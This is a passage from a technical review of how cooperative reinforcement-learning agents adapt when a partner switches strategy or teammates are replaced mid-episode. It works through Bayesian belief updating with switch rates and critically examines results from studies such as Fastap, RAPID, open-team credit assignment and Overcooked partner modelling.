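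*Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) first optimises a policy for one fixed reference partner. It then estimates how the best policy would shift as a parameter of the partner's behaviour changes, and corrects the policy by linear extrapolation. This correction suits small changes, but a partner's switch to the opposite strategy is probably too large for it.

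It is difficult to show experimentally that the target alone is at fault. Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, came close with a game in which two "cops" must reach the same robber together and one does not know which robber the other is chasing. They included an oracle that always knew which robber its teammate was chasing but not when the teammate would switch. In one maze, with a teammate that switched once, the oracle's team needed 76 steps on average, against 64 for an agent that had to infer which robber its teammate was chasing. Sarratt and Jhala suggest that the oracle may have committed too early to a poor decision because it could not foresee the switch. But in the same maze the oracle was also slower with a teammate that never switched, at 40 steps against 25, so something else must have slowed it down in that case.

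**Memory.** An agent that accumulates evidence about its partner from the first step treats all of it as evidence about the same policy. Mirsky and colleagues call Bayesian updating on the history of interaction the dominant way to identify a teammate's type, where a type is a hypothesis about how the teammate chooses its actions. *RecBayes* (2025) describes a recent version in which the agent starts with a probability for each known combination of team and task and updates it at every step. Memory can cause failures even in an agent that was never trained. When its partner changes type, a hand-written planner with a perfect model of every type and the right response to each will still act on the wrong model until new evidence changes its belief.

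If every test holds the partner fixed, an agent that would fail after a switch can still get a perfect score. Sarratt and Jhala point out that in an earlier study of their game, the teammate picked one target at the start and kept it. Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) that research on ad hoc teamwork does not usually address teammates who learn or adapt over time. Formal models for changing teammates do exist. *Shapley Machine* (2025) lists some for teammates that vary only between episodes and others for teammates that change within one.

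A poor evaluation can lead researchers to choose the wrong agent. Agents that are prepared for a partner switch usually perform worse when no switch happens, so a benchmark with fixed partners captures this loss but not how much the preparation helps after a switch.

### Thirty contrary actions or two

The memory problem can be worked out exactly. Suppose there are two types of partner, and at each step the first takes some telltale action with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 0.9/0.1 = 9 each time the ego agent sees this action, and divides them by 9 each time it sees any other.

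If the agent starts from even odds and the partner takes the telltale action 30 times in a row, the odds rise to 9³⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) to 1 in favor of the first type. If the partner then switches to the second type and stops taking the telltale action, the agent needs 30 contrary actions to get back to even odds. The arithmetic is correct for an agent that is certain the type cannot change, and such an agent attributes the first few contrary actions to chance.

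Now let the agent allow for a chance h that the partner switches type between one step and the next. If the odds after the last action were O, the odds before the next one are

O′ = ((1 − h)O + h) / (hO + 1 − h)

However large O becomes, O′ cannot exceed (1 − h)/h. With h = 0.02, the limit is 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the partner has just changed, the agent can't be more than 98 per cent sure of the partner's type before seeing what the partner does next. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived this rule in logarithmic form to study how people make decisions when the source of a signal can change without warning.

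| Contrary actions after 30 telltale ones | Odds on the first type, no switches allowed | Odds on the first type, 2 per cent chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁸ to 1 | 392 to 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁷ to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁶ to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |
| 30 | 1 to 1 | 0.003 to 1 |

(The 392 is higher than 49 because it includes the latest revealing action.) Two contrary actions are enough to make the second type about twice as likely as the first.

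Real partners of these types would be less consistent. The first type takes the telltale action nine times in ten, so the evidence for it grows by a net 0.8 actions per step and shrinks at the same rate after the switch. An agent that rules out switches therefore needs, on average, as many steps with the new policy as it spent with the old one before it considers the new policy more likely. That happens at about step 40 if the switch comes at step 20, and at about the end of a 400-step game of Overcooked if the switch comes at step 200.

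An early switch is therefore an easy test. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* attributes its method's quick recovery to keeping a probability distribution over whole sets of capabilities. But the partner changed after only five tasks, so the method may not have had much evidence about the first partner to overcome. Repeating the test with a switch after fifty tasks would be useful.

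### The price of expecting a switch

An agent that concludes its partner has switched after two contrary actions in a row will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the partner is of the first type and never changes. One in ten of its actions is not the telltale one, so two such actions in a row occur about once every 110 steps, and the agent makes this mistake three to four times in a 400-step game.

In this example the mistake is usually brief, since the next telltale action corrects the belief. It matters more if the agent has meanwhile done something it can't undo. An assumed switch rate of h = 0.001 limits the prior odds to 999 to 1. Reversing the belief then takes four contrary actions instead of two, but false alarms drop to one in several thousand steps. Most of the benefit comes from allowing for the possibility that the partner might change.

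Noisier partners make the choice harder. Glaze and colleagues found that the conflict between following a steady signal and noticing a change is most severe when each piece of evidence is weak, and fades as the evidence gets stronger. Their rule depends on h, the expected probability of a switch between one signal and the next. At h = 0 it adds up all the evidence, and at h = 0.5 it uses only the latest piece. In their experiment, volunteers judged which of two sources was producing a series of signals, without being told how often the source changed. They still adjusted to the rate, though imperfectly, so people can apparently learn from experience how much to expect a switch.

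In Sarratt and Jhala's game of cops and robbers, the agent mixes its belief after each update with the uniform belief it started from, so the probability of an unlikely target never gets close to zero. It recognised a change of target significantly faster than a standard Bayesian agent in six of ten comparisons. In one maze, with a teammate that switched once, it needed about 12 observed actions to recognise the change instead of 19. With a teammate in the same maze that switched at random, it again recovered faster but had the right target on only 36 per cent of steps, against 41 per cent for the standard agent. Sarratt and Jhala attribute results like this to noise, which made up a tenth of the teammates' moves. The faster recovery still helped the team, which finished in 29 steps instead of 35.

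Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, identified the lag as a general problem for agents that reason about types. They write that a belief about the partner's type, if carried forward from the beginning, often takes many steps to reflect a new type. Their method detects a change of type and then discards the evidence from before it. A neural network detects whether the best-fitting type has changed, based on how well each type explains the partner's last few actions.

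They tested it in a grid game where two predators must capture the same stationary prey. The partner's type is the prey it is heading for. A predator that starts a capture is locked in place, so a wrong guess about the partner's type can lose the game. By the paper's formula, the partner takes the best step towards its prey only about 60 per cent of the time when all five moves are open.

The detector's usefulness depended on how much history it received. It classified 88 per cent of cases correctly with 20 steps, 53 per cent with 14 and 22 per cent with 10. When partners switched, teams using the 20-step detector finished fastest, while teams using the 14-step and 10-step detectors took longer than teams whose ego agent ignored the possibility of switches. When partners never switched, the 14-step and 10-step detectors again slowed teams down, while the 20-step detector did about as well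 as no detector.

Even the good detector is slow. It checks for a change in the middle of its window, so with a 20-step window it can detect a partner switch only about ten steps after it happens. This delay is long in a short game, but it does not grow with the length of the earlier partnership.

An established Bayesian method for detecting changes did worst of all with switching partners. It assumes that the data between two changes come from a single fixed distribution, which is false for a partner whose moves depend on its position. An agent that allows for switches therefore also needs a good model of ordinary behaviour. With a bad model, it will keep detecting switches that have not happened, and may do better not to look for them.

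Ravula and colleagues deal only with the memory. They note that look-ahead planners keep the current types fixed for the whole simulation, and they leave planning for future switches to later work. An agent could therefore use their detector and still have the inflated 100-point estimate from the earlier example.

A simpler option is for the agent to forget old information as it takes in new. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues make algorithms that do this the second of their five groups of learning algorithms, which they sort by how the algorithms treat other agents. In *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network that receives only a limited stretch of history to settle quickly on a description of its surroundings. In a grid world, it adapted ten times faster after a change than earlier methods, though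 the changes were to the environment and not to a partner.

### What a trained memory approximates

There is a theoretical reason to expect a trained hidden state to behave somewhat like the Bayesian agent above, even though most agents in this report have no list of types and none is programmed with Bayes' rule.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set it out for a network that predicts a sequence. Training resets the network's memory, draws a source at random from some collection, and has the network predict each observation from that source in turn. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what actually happened. The network never learns which source it is facing. The predictions with the lowest average penalty are therefore

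P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

where θ stands for the source. This is the Bayesian prediction, with each source weighted by how well it explains the past. A network that minimises the penalty has to act as if it were computing these weights, though it may never represent them explicitly. After training, the hidden state does all the updating.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network trained on sequences of ten coin tosses. When plotted, its hidden states formed a grid much like a table of heads and tails counts so far. Those counts are all a Bayesian would need to remember about a coin of unknown bias. They extend the argument to agents that act for reward, a harder case because the agent has to learn good actions while it learns to infer the source.

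Now let θ be the partner's policy. If training draws one partner per episode, ideal training produces an agent that assigns no probability to a switch. In the example above, this agent would need 30 contrary actions. That would not be a defect of training, because no other agent would do better on the training episodes. An agent trained with only one partner is even worse off, because it has a single hypothesis and no amount of evidence can shift it to another.

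A network with memory can learn to handle switches if it is trained on them, at least in simple cases. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, on sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one changed abruptly at points not marked in the input. Two of the patterns of change had an exact Bayesian solution to compare against, and the best networks of nearly every kind came close to it. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and predicted the changes perfectly.

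Networks trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as did the exact Bayesian methods built for the first pattern. One LSTM was trained on sequences in which a change was most likely at step 128. On a sequence twice as long with no changes, its predictions got worse mainly around steps 128 and 384. By analogy, an agent whose partner always changed at step 200 in training might learn to expect a change only at that step.

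This makes it plausible that a lack of switches in training causes the lag, but does not prove it, because Genewein and colleagues did not train any network entirely without switches. Their networks also only predicted binary digits, which is very different from cooking soup with a partner. Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020) are less optimistic about agents that act. In *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, they write that recurrent policies could in principle handle tasks that change during an episode, but that training them takes prohibitively long and often ends in a poor solution.

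Using the theory to predict what happens after a first switch also faces a serious objection. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates that near-Bayesian behaviour requires a network that can represent the Bayesian solution and training that fully converges on it. Even then, the guarantee is an average over the training sequences. With a fixed partner of either type, the probability of any particular sequence of 30 telltale actions followed by 30 contrary ones is 0.09³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³², so no training run will include it. The network's behaviour on such a sequence has practically no effect on its training penalty, so training does not determine that behaviour. Ortega and colleagues say much the same about combinations of memory and input that never came up in training, where accuracy depends on how well the network generalises.

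Real networks may well do better than the ideal. An LSTM has limited room to store a count and may lose some of it at every step. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of its accumulated evidence from one step to the next. After 30 telltale actions it holds the equivalent of fewer than 10, and seven contrary actions then reverse its belief. Because it loses old evidence, this network would recover quickly from a switch without ever having trained on one.

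Trained networks may do worse than an ideal Bayesian agent, which adapts to a new partner slowly but does eventually adapt. A network could end up in a hidden state that it never reached in training and produce useless actions for the rest of the episode. If an agent never recovers, slow Bayesian updating is a poor explanation for its failure.

An experimenter can tell these cases apart by varying when the partner switches policy. If the agent adds up evidence as an ideal reasoner would when assuming a fixed partner, its recovery time should grow roughly in proportion to the time it spent with the old policy. If it gradually forgets old evidence, or has learned to expect switches, recovery time should level off as that time increases. The test works only if the new policy stays fixed after the switch, because a partner that is still learning may also adapt slowly, and the score would then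 reflect both delays.

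## Teammates replaced during a cooperative task

Replacing partners mid-episode should lower the score if an agent's memory still describes a partner who has gone. Zhang and colleagues tested this in four fully cooperative tasks. They compared their own method, Fastap, with five existing ones, both when teammates stayed and when they changed.

### A timer that brings in new teammates

The setting is an open decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (open Dec-POMDP). A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative game in which each agent acts on its own partial view, and "open" means that the set of agents can change during play. Some agents, called ego agents, are controlled, and the rest are uncontrolled teammates. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a set of teammates and a random number of steps. After that many steps, a new set of teammates takes over and the environment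 draws another number. The ego agents stay for the whole episode and get no notice of the change.

*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of this model in which the next set of active agents can depend on the state of the game and the agents' actions. For example, a firefighter leaves when its suppressant runs out. In Fastap's setting, the timer does not depend on the agents' behaviour, so the controlled agents cannot cause or prevent a replacement.

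Level-based foraging is the task with the most detailed results. Up to four agents move around a 6 × 6 grid containing three pieces of food, and each agent sees only the 3 × 3 block around itself. Every agent and every food has a level, and agents next to a food can collect it together if their levels add up to at least the food's. Each food's level is at least the combined level of the three weakest agents, so the two controlled agents usually need help. A food is worth its share of the total food level, so a team that collects all three earns 1. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and with waiting times of 5 to 8 steps, a full episode contains three or four replacements.

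The other tasks are predator-prey, where two controlled predators and one teammate chase a faster prey; cooperative navigation, where up to four agents spread out over four landmarks without colliding; and a StarCraft battle, where seven controlled units and three teammates fight 14 enemies.

### What the fixed-teammate scores hid

All the methods in the comparison build on QMIX, which learns a value function for each agent and a network that combines these into a value for the team. The foraging returns were:

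| Method | How it deals with teammates | Fixed teammates | Replaced every 5–8 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | General recurrent memory only | 0.569 | 0.306 | 46% |
| ODITS | Learns a summary of the team situation that helps raise the return | 0.637 | 0.352 | 45% |
| PEARL | Infers a probabilistic summary of the task from recent experience | 0.507 | 0.288 | 43% |
| ESCP | Trains a summary of its surroundings to settle quickly | 0.618 | 0.404 | 35% |
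| LIAM | Predicts teammates' current observations and actions | 0.597 | 0.415 | 30% |
| Fastap | Groups teammates by behaviour and trains a summary to settle quickly | 0.642 | 0.562 | 12% |

Fastap beat ODITS by only 0.005 with fixed teammates, less than the standard deviation of either score, but by 0.210 when teammates were replaced. A developer who tested only with fixed teammates would have had no reason to prefer Fastap to ODITS, and would have ranked LIAM fourth, although it came second when teammates changed. All six methods also did worse with changing teammates in the other three tasks, and Fastap's score fell the least in most of the four tasks.

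### How Fastap works

To begin training, Zhang and colleagues generate many groups of teammates with ordinary multi-agent learning and record some of each group's play. One network compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the group's actions from that list and the states of the game. The method then assigns each new group to a cluster of similar groups or starts a new cluster for it.

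The choice depends partly on how well each cluster predicts the new group's actions and partly on a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. For the k-th group, the rule gives these prior probabilities:

P(existing cluster m) = n_m / (k − 1 + α)

P(new cluster) = α / (k − 1 + α)

Here n_m is the number of groups already in cluster m, and α controls how readily new clusters form. In foraging, α was 0.5. Suppose seven groups have formed one cluster of four and one of three. The eighth group then has a prior probability of 0.53 of joining the larger cluster, 0.40 of joining the smaller one, and 0.07 of starting a new one. It gets its own cluster only if its actions are about eight times as likely under its own summary as under the larger cluster's summary.

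Clustering keeps the agents from learning distinctions that don't matter. When Zhang and colleagues paired teammates across eight groups, some groups cooperated well with each other, which suggests they behaved alike. After clustering, members of different clusters cooperated poorly.

Next comes a context encoder, a recurrent network that sees the whole game during training and outputs a list of numbers z at every step. This context is meant to identify the cluster that the current teammates belong to. The encoder minimises

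L = Σ_m E‖z_t^m − z̄^m‖² − log det R

where z_t^m is the context at step t with teammates from cluster m, and z̄^m is the running average for that cluster. The squared distance penalises every step at which the context is far from its cluster's average, so the encoder has to get there early and stay there. It could do this trivially by giving every cluster the same context. The other term prevents that. R is a table of similarities between the clusters' averages, running from 0 for very distant ones to 1 for identical ones. With two clusters of similarity r, det R = 1 − r², so the penalty −log(1 − r²) is close to zero when the clusters are far apart and grows without limit as they merge.

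During play, an agent can't see the whole grid, so each controlled agent has a local encoder that receives only that agent's observations and actions. Training makes the local encoder's output as informative as possible about the global context, applies the same settling penalty, and has the encoder reconstruct what the teammates observed and did. The agent chooses its actions from its own history and this local context. The global encoder is used only during training.

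### Noticing a change and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues removed Fastap's components one at a time in foraging and predator-prey. In foraging, removing the clustering did the most harm. The return fell from 0.562 to 0.400 with changing teammates, but only from 0.642 to 0.594 with fixed teammates. In predator-prey, removing the objective that ties the local context to the global one did the most harm. Reconstructing the teammates' observations and actions helped slightly.

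The researchers also recorded the contexts during a test episode and reduced each one to a single number. Fastap's context shifted promptly when the teammates changed and otherwise stayed flat. LIAM's context lagged and was unstable, as one would expect if it still contained evidence about the teammates who had left. Fastap without clustering also responded quickly, but its context drifted when the teammates were similar to others it had encountered.

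The returns don't follow these curves closely. LIAM, whose context lags, earned 0.415, while Fastap without clustering, whose context changes quickly, earned 0.400. Detecting a new team quickly therefore seems not to be enough, and the context must also correspond to something the agent has learned to do. The curves illustrate the lag well, but there are too few of them to show how much of the lost return it caused.

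### Did the agents practise with replacements?

The main text contradicts itself about whether teammates change during training episodes. According to its description of the method, teammates stay the same throughout each training episode and change suddenly only in evaluation. But the results describe waiting times of 5 to 8 steps as the training distribution. The text also reports an experiment that trained Fastap for 600,000 steps with waits of 5 to 8 steps and then continued with waits of 3 to 6, which makes little sense if training contained no replacements.

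If no teammates were replaced during training, the table shows how the agents perform when they first encounter replacements. Fastap's result would then mean that a suitable training objective can prevent most of the loss without any practice with replacements. If all six methods did train with replacements, a lack of practice can't explain why five of them failed badly.

The supplement by Zhang and colleagues supports the first reading. Its training procedure draws one teammate group per episode and keeps it, and the timer appears only in the testing procedure. Fastap's success then needs explaining, because an encoder that identified its teammates within a few steps and ignored everything afterwards would satisfy the settling penalty very well but never detect a replacement. The trained encoder evidently did detect replacements, but the penalty did not guarantee this.

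The supplement also shows that ESCP was tested at a disadvantage. The version in this comparison kept the full history, while the original, by Luo and colleagues, uses only a limited stretch of it. The 35 per cent loss is therefore a poor guide to how the original would perform.

The study's results for four more sets of waiting times are much less reliable. With waits of exactly 3 steps, QMIX has a mean return of 0.222 and a standard deviation of 0.314. Three results of 0, 0 and 2/3 would produce these figures, and a team earns 2/3 for collecting two of three equal foods. The ODITS result for waits of 3 to 6 steps, 0.444 with the same deviation, fits 0, 2/3 and 2/3. These conditions may rest on as few as three episodes per method. Another warning sign is that waits of 6 or 7 steps and waits of 5 to 8 steps both average 6.5, but ODITS has a return of 0.487 with the former and 0.352 with the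 latter. With waits of 2 to 9 steps, ESCP's lead over Fastap, 0.514 to 0.484, is not evidence that ESCP is better, because both deviations are around 0.3. The main comparison is more reliable, with deviations between 0.002 and 0.038 under replacement.

In foraging and navigation, either one or two teammates are present at a time, so a replacement can change their number as well as their policies. A team that loses a member while walking to a food may be too weak to collect it. Zhang and colleagues have no best-response control to separate this unavoidable loss from poor adaptation. However, Fastap scored 0.562 with changing teammates, 0.210 more than ODITS, so most of ODITS's loss of 0.285 was avoidable. Performance also fell in predator-prey and StarCraft, where the number of teammates stays constant, so missing teammates can't fully explain the losses.

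### Teams whose size changes

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) use "open" for teams of varying size and composition, but both draw the team once, at the start. Their results therefore cover unfamiliar teammates but not the replacement of teammates during play.

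In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023) train an agent whose teammates come and go during play. An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed length, which is a problem when a teammate joins. Their agent instead uses a graph neural network, which treats each teammate as a node and accepts any number of them. The agent infers each teammate's type, predicts its next action, and estimates the value of the whole team's joint action. It earned significantly more reward than agents trained with standard methods, even when teammates arrived and left in a pattern it had not encountered in training. Rahman and colleagues attribute this advantage to the agent learning how its teammates' actions affect it.

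They then hid part of the environment, so that the agent also had to estimate whether unseen teammates were present. Methods based on particle filters, which track many guesses at once, made the best estimates. But methods based on autoencoders, which compress observations into a short summary, earned higher returns because they represented the state and the teammates' actions more accurately. As with Fastap and LIAM, detecting a change in the team helps little unless the agent also knows how to respond.

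*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) also allows a teammate to stay but change type from one time step to the next. In principle, one model can then cover both a replacement and a change of type.

Cao and colleagues' furniture-carrying policy handled a change in team size in both demonstrations. In one, a fourth agent walked up to three others carrying a table and found a free place on the rim. In the other, one of five carriers left, and the remaining four spread out and carried the table to its target. However, all the carriers ran the same policy, so no newcomer behaved in a way unfamiliar to the others.

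### Fewer hands, weaker hands and misplaced credit

When a team's members change during a task, a falling score can be very hard to interpret. In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) trained two standard algorithms, DQN and MAPPO, to fight simulated wildfires on a 3 × 3 grid. Average reward fell considerably in a condition where agents had to stop fighting to recharge or repair their equipment and later returned. Saleh Abadi and Soh blame faulty credit assignment, meaning that the algorithm attributes a result to the wrong agent or action. They cite noisier training losses and training that took about 1.2 times as long.

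That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. When a firefighter is away, fewer agents are fighting the fire, so even a perfectly coordinated team would do worse. Training losses also tend to be noisier in a less predictable environment, whether or not credit is assigned correctly. The same problem affects an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which removing one agent from a coverage task raised the completion time by about 50 per cent and removing two nearly tripled it. Even a team of three that divided its work perfectly would slow down by about this much, since two agents need one and a half times as long as three, and one needs three times as long.

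Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the team size constant. Four agents cover landmarks, and each replacement puts a weak agent in place of a strong one. Even the return of a simple greedy policy, which they ran as a check, fell from −7.24 with no replacements to −28.64 at the highest replacement rate. (Returns are negative because agents lose points for distance and collisions.) Some of this loss is unrelated to adaptation, because the newcomer covers less ground even if it takes over the old agent's position.

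Their method tries to keep such losses from distorting what the remaining agents learn. It splits the expected return into four parts:

Q(h, a, e) = μ(h) + q_A(h, a) + q_E(h, e) + q_AE(h, a, e)

Here h is the history so far, a is the agents' joint action, and e is the replacement event. The term μ is the average value, q_A is the effect of the action, q_E is the effect of the event whatever the agents do, and q_AE is the extra value of an action under a particular event.

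For example, suppose an agent can stay where it is or move to cover a teammate's landmark. If the teammate remains, staying earns 10 and moving earns 8. If a weak agent replaces the teammate, staying earns 4 and moving earns 7. If both actions and both events are equally likely, the average return is 7.25. Moving is the better choice after a replacement, but it earns 7, so an algorithm that compares it with the overall average will treat it as a mistake. If the algorithm instead uses the average return after a replacement, which is 5.5, moving gets a credit of +1.5 and staying gets −1.5.

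The gain in practice was small. At the highest replacement rate, their method scored −38.3, against −39.2 for a version of MAPPO whose critic also received information about replacements. At low rates, plain MAPPO did as well or better. Thakur and Singhal describe the result as a trend, not a decisive win. More worryingly, the greedy policy scored −28.64 at the highest rate, better than every trained method. If the returns are on the same scale, none of the trained agents had learned the task well, and the differences between them are weak evidence of how well a competent agent could cope with turnover.

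*TANDEM* addresses another source of poor training. MAPPO and similar algorithms train agents with a critic that sees the whole game, then remove it for play, so the agents can come to depend on guidance they will not have. Saleh Abadi and colleagues let the critic correct an agent only where the agent's own partial view would mislead its training. They tested this on three tasks, including a wildfire task in which agents and fires come and go. Their method had the highest return in eight of nine set-ups, and removing the mechanism that decides when to correct an agent hurt performance most when the team and the fires could change. In their model, an absent agent observes nothing and resumes its old history when it returns, so it may have outdated information about its team.

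### Handing over to a later teammate

A replacement can also go wrong because of what the departing agent failed to do. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies "staggered participation", where agents work on the same task during different parts of an episode, which may or may not overlap. Early agents gather information and later ones act on it, so an early agent's choice may help only after it has left, and only if its successor uses the information well.

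Qiao and colleagues' training method teaches early agents to collect the information likely to be most useful to their successors, and uses recorded successes and failures to teach later agents how to use what they inherit. They added the method to three standard algorithms and made 60 comparisons across simulated navigation and warehouse tasks. Task completion rose in every comparison, by an average of 14.1 percentage points. The gain averaged 15.1 points when the periods did not overlap and 11.7 points in the condition with the most overlap, although the schedules also differed in other ways.

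In one example, a drone explored for the first 200 steps of a 600-step episode and a ground vehicle then took over. Two of the four possible jobs were decoys. With ordinary MAPPO, the drone left no information about which jobs were real, and the vehicle tried a decoy before completing one real job at step 577. With the new training, the drone left correct information about three of the jobs, and the vehicle completed both real ones by step 484. Each drone had mapped 48 of the 144 cells.

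When Qiao and colleagues removed the inherited information from the later agents' extra training, completion fell by 10.7 points on average. Part of the loss from replacing a teammate may therefore arise before the replacement, and a successor with faster memory would not recover it. But Qiao and colleagues trained and tested the agents separately on each schedule, with successors from the same training run. The gains show that agents can learn to prepare for a handover they have practised, but do not show how they would manage with an unfamiliar successor or an unexpected departure.

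## Training with partner changes and what the memory learns

An ordinary recurrent network can recover from a partner switch if its training includes switches. The clearest evidence comes from *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, in which Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues regularly changed a recurrent agent's partner during training episodes. Unlike Fastap, the network had no component for modelling partners. It is harder to tell how much this training contributed to its recovery, because some agents recover without it, and others never adapt despite having a large memory and many training partners.

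### A cook that practised with switches

In this version of Overcooked, the work has two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Every partner can do both, but at different speeds. Each partner has a waiting time for each subtask, which is the number of steps between one action and the next. In training these times were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, and the tests used a different set. The ego agent, which decides what the partner works on, should assign the subtask the partner does faster, but it can only infer the waiting times from the partner's behavior.

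Mon-Williams and colleagues fixed the ego agent's own waiting time at two steps. When they made the agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work alone. When they made it slower, it struggled to learn an effective policy.

Episodes in the switching experiment lasted 600 steps. In half of the training episodes, the partner switched once, at a random point between steps 180 and 420. In the tests, the switch always came at step 300, from a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving to one with the opposite profile. In all three layouts shown, soup output rose, fell after the switch, and rose again. The recovery coincided with a change in how the agent divided the work, as it kept the partner mostly on ingredients before the switch and mostly on serving afterwards.

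The hidden state changed too. Mon-Williams and colleagues averaged it over each half of the episode and plotted the averages on a two-dimensional map that places similar states close together. The averages from before the switch lay roughly where they do in episodes with a constant partner of the first kind, and those from after the switch lay in the region typical of the second kind. Evidence about the old partner therefore did not dominate the memory for the rest of the episode, but the map does not show how quickly the memory changed, because each point averages about 300 steps.

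### What the hidden state contains

Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the memory holds. A linear probe is a single-layer classifier, trained here to predict the partner's speed at one subtask from the agent's hidden state. The researchers recorded episodes with 46 different partners and trained separate probes on the hidden states up to various points in the episode. At the very start, when the memory was blank, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner.

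Accuracy was highest for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their subtasks. It was lowest for an agent that had trained with the same range of partners but had no influence over them. That agent's hidden state held less information about its partner's speed than that of an agent trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that a network learns to represent its partner's abilities when its decisions depend on them. An agent that can't assign subtasks gains little reward from remembering which one its partner is good at.

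A probe can find information that the agent never uses. Probe accuracy also rose for the agent trained with a single partner, even though nothing in its training required it to tell partners apart. A partner's speed affects much of what the agent sees, and a recurrent network carries some of that information forward. The comparison between agents may also be confounded. According to the appendix, the partner that the agent couldn't influence changed subtask halfway through. If this happened within each episode, the agent saw only one of the two subtasks in the first half, which would lower the probe's accuracy for the other subtask however good the agent's memory was.

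Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a partner's abilities matter for more than assigning subtasks. It used "blind" agents, which perceive only their own square, the direction they face and what they are holding. Their partner's job was always to prepare ingredients, but its competence varied. Some test partners never acted at random and others always did. The agent should leave a good partner to its work and take over more from a bad one. Blind agents that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode with unfamiliar ones, compared with 5.8 for blind agents that had trained with one partner. A blind agent without memory delivered only 1.08, but this is weak evidence about partner modelling, because a blind agent needs memory to find its way around the kitchen.

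### How much the practice explains

Neither the main text nor the appendix reports the obvious control, an agent trained without partner switches and then tested with one. The experiment therefore shows that a standard recurrent network can recover from a switch after this training, but not that the training was necessary. A network whose memory of old evidence gradually fades might have recovered without it.

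The test is also fairly easy. The two partners differ in speed but not in goals, and both obey the ego agent's assignments. Once the agent notices that the partner has become slow at its current subtask, it can fix most of the problem with one action. It would be much harder to adapt to a partner that began using a different route, wanted a different dish or ignored instructions.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also ran the training five times per layout and reported the agent with the highest return, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how reliably it does so. The appendix lists a selected agent for each of the five layouts, though the switch test covers only three. It also mentions occasional failures to adapt in the accompanying videos.

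Step 300 is also the midpoint of the period in which partners switched during training, and no training episode had more than one switch. Under the Bayesian account of memory, an ideal agent trained this way would recover from the first switch and then treat the new partner as permanent. Tests with a switch at step 100, or with two switches in an episode, would show whether the network had learned to track its partner or only to expect a single switch around the middle.

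*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* tests the cause more closely. It compares an agent that keeps an explicit belief about its partner's strategy with a "static-regret" version of the same agent. (Static regret measures a learner against the best single choice for a whole stream of data, which is a poor standard if the right choice changes partway through.) When the experimenters replaced the partner's policy halfway through an episode, the static version failed to update its belief and received less reward in the second half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier paper that appears to describe the same experiment, attributes the failure to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the original partner. Since the two agents differ in how they update their beliefs, the result is fairly direct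 evidence that old observations can cause the loss of cooperation. However, an agent with a plain hidden state instead of an explicit belief may behave differently.

The timing of partner changes in training also matters. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn one task after another, trained an ego agent with eight fixed partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. With ordinary training, the agent forgot much of what it had learned whenever a new partner replaced the old one, and in the Coordination Ring layout it delivered almost no soup. The agent retained far more when trained with either of two methods that discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier partners. This forgetting happens in the weights over a long training run, so it is a different problem from a hidden state that is slow to change within an episode. An agent that meets its partners in long blocks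 sees plenty of partner changes but gets almost no practice at noticing one during play.

### Having to go and look

Ma and colleagues studied a kitchen where the ego agent often can't see its partner, unlike the agent in Mon-Williams and colleagues' main experiments. The ego agent prepares dishes on the left side of a counter, and the partner delivers them on the right. A wall also separates an upper room from a lower one, and each agent sees only the room it is in. Each partner handles only the ingredients and dishes of its preferred recipe, one of nine, so most of what the ego agent sees reveals little about which dish the partner will accept. The ego agent can find out more by walking into the lower room, but the trip earns no immediate reward.

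Their method, PACE, rewards the agent for finding out. During training, a second part of the network guesses from the record of play which of the 18 training partners is present. The agent then receives a bonus proportional to the probability that this guess assigns to the right partner:

total reward = task reward + c × P(correct partner | record so far)

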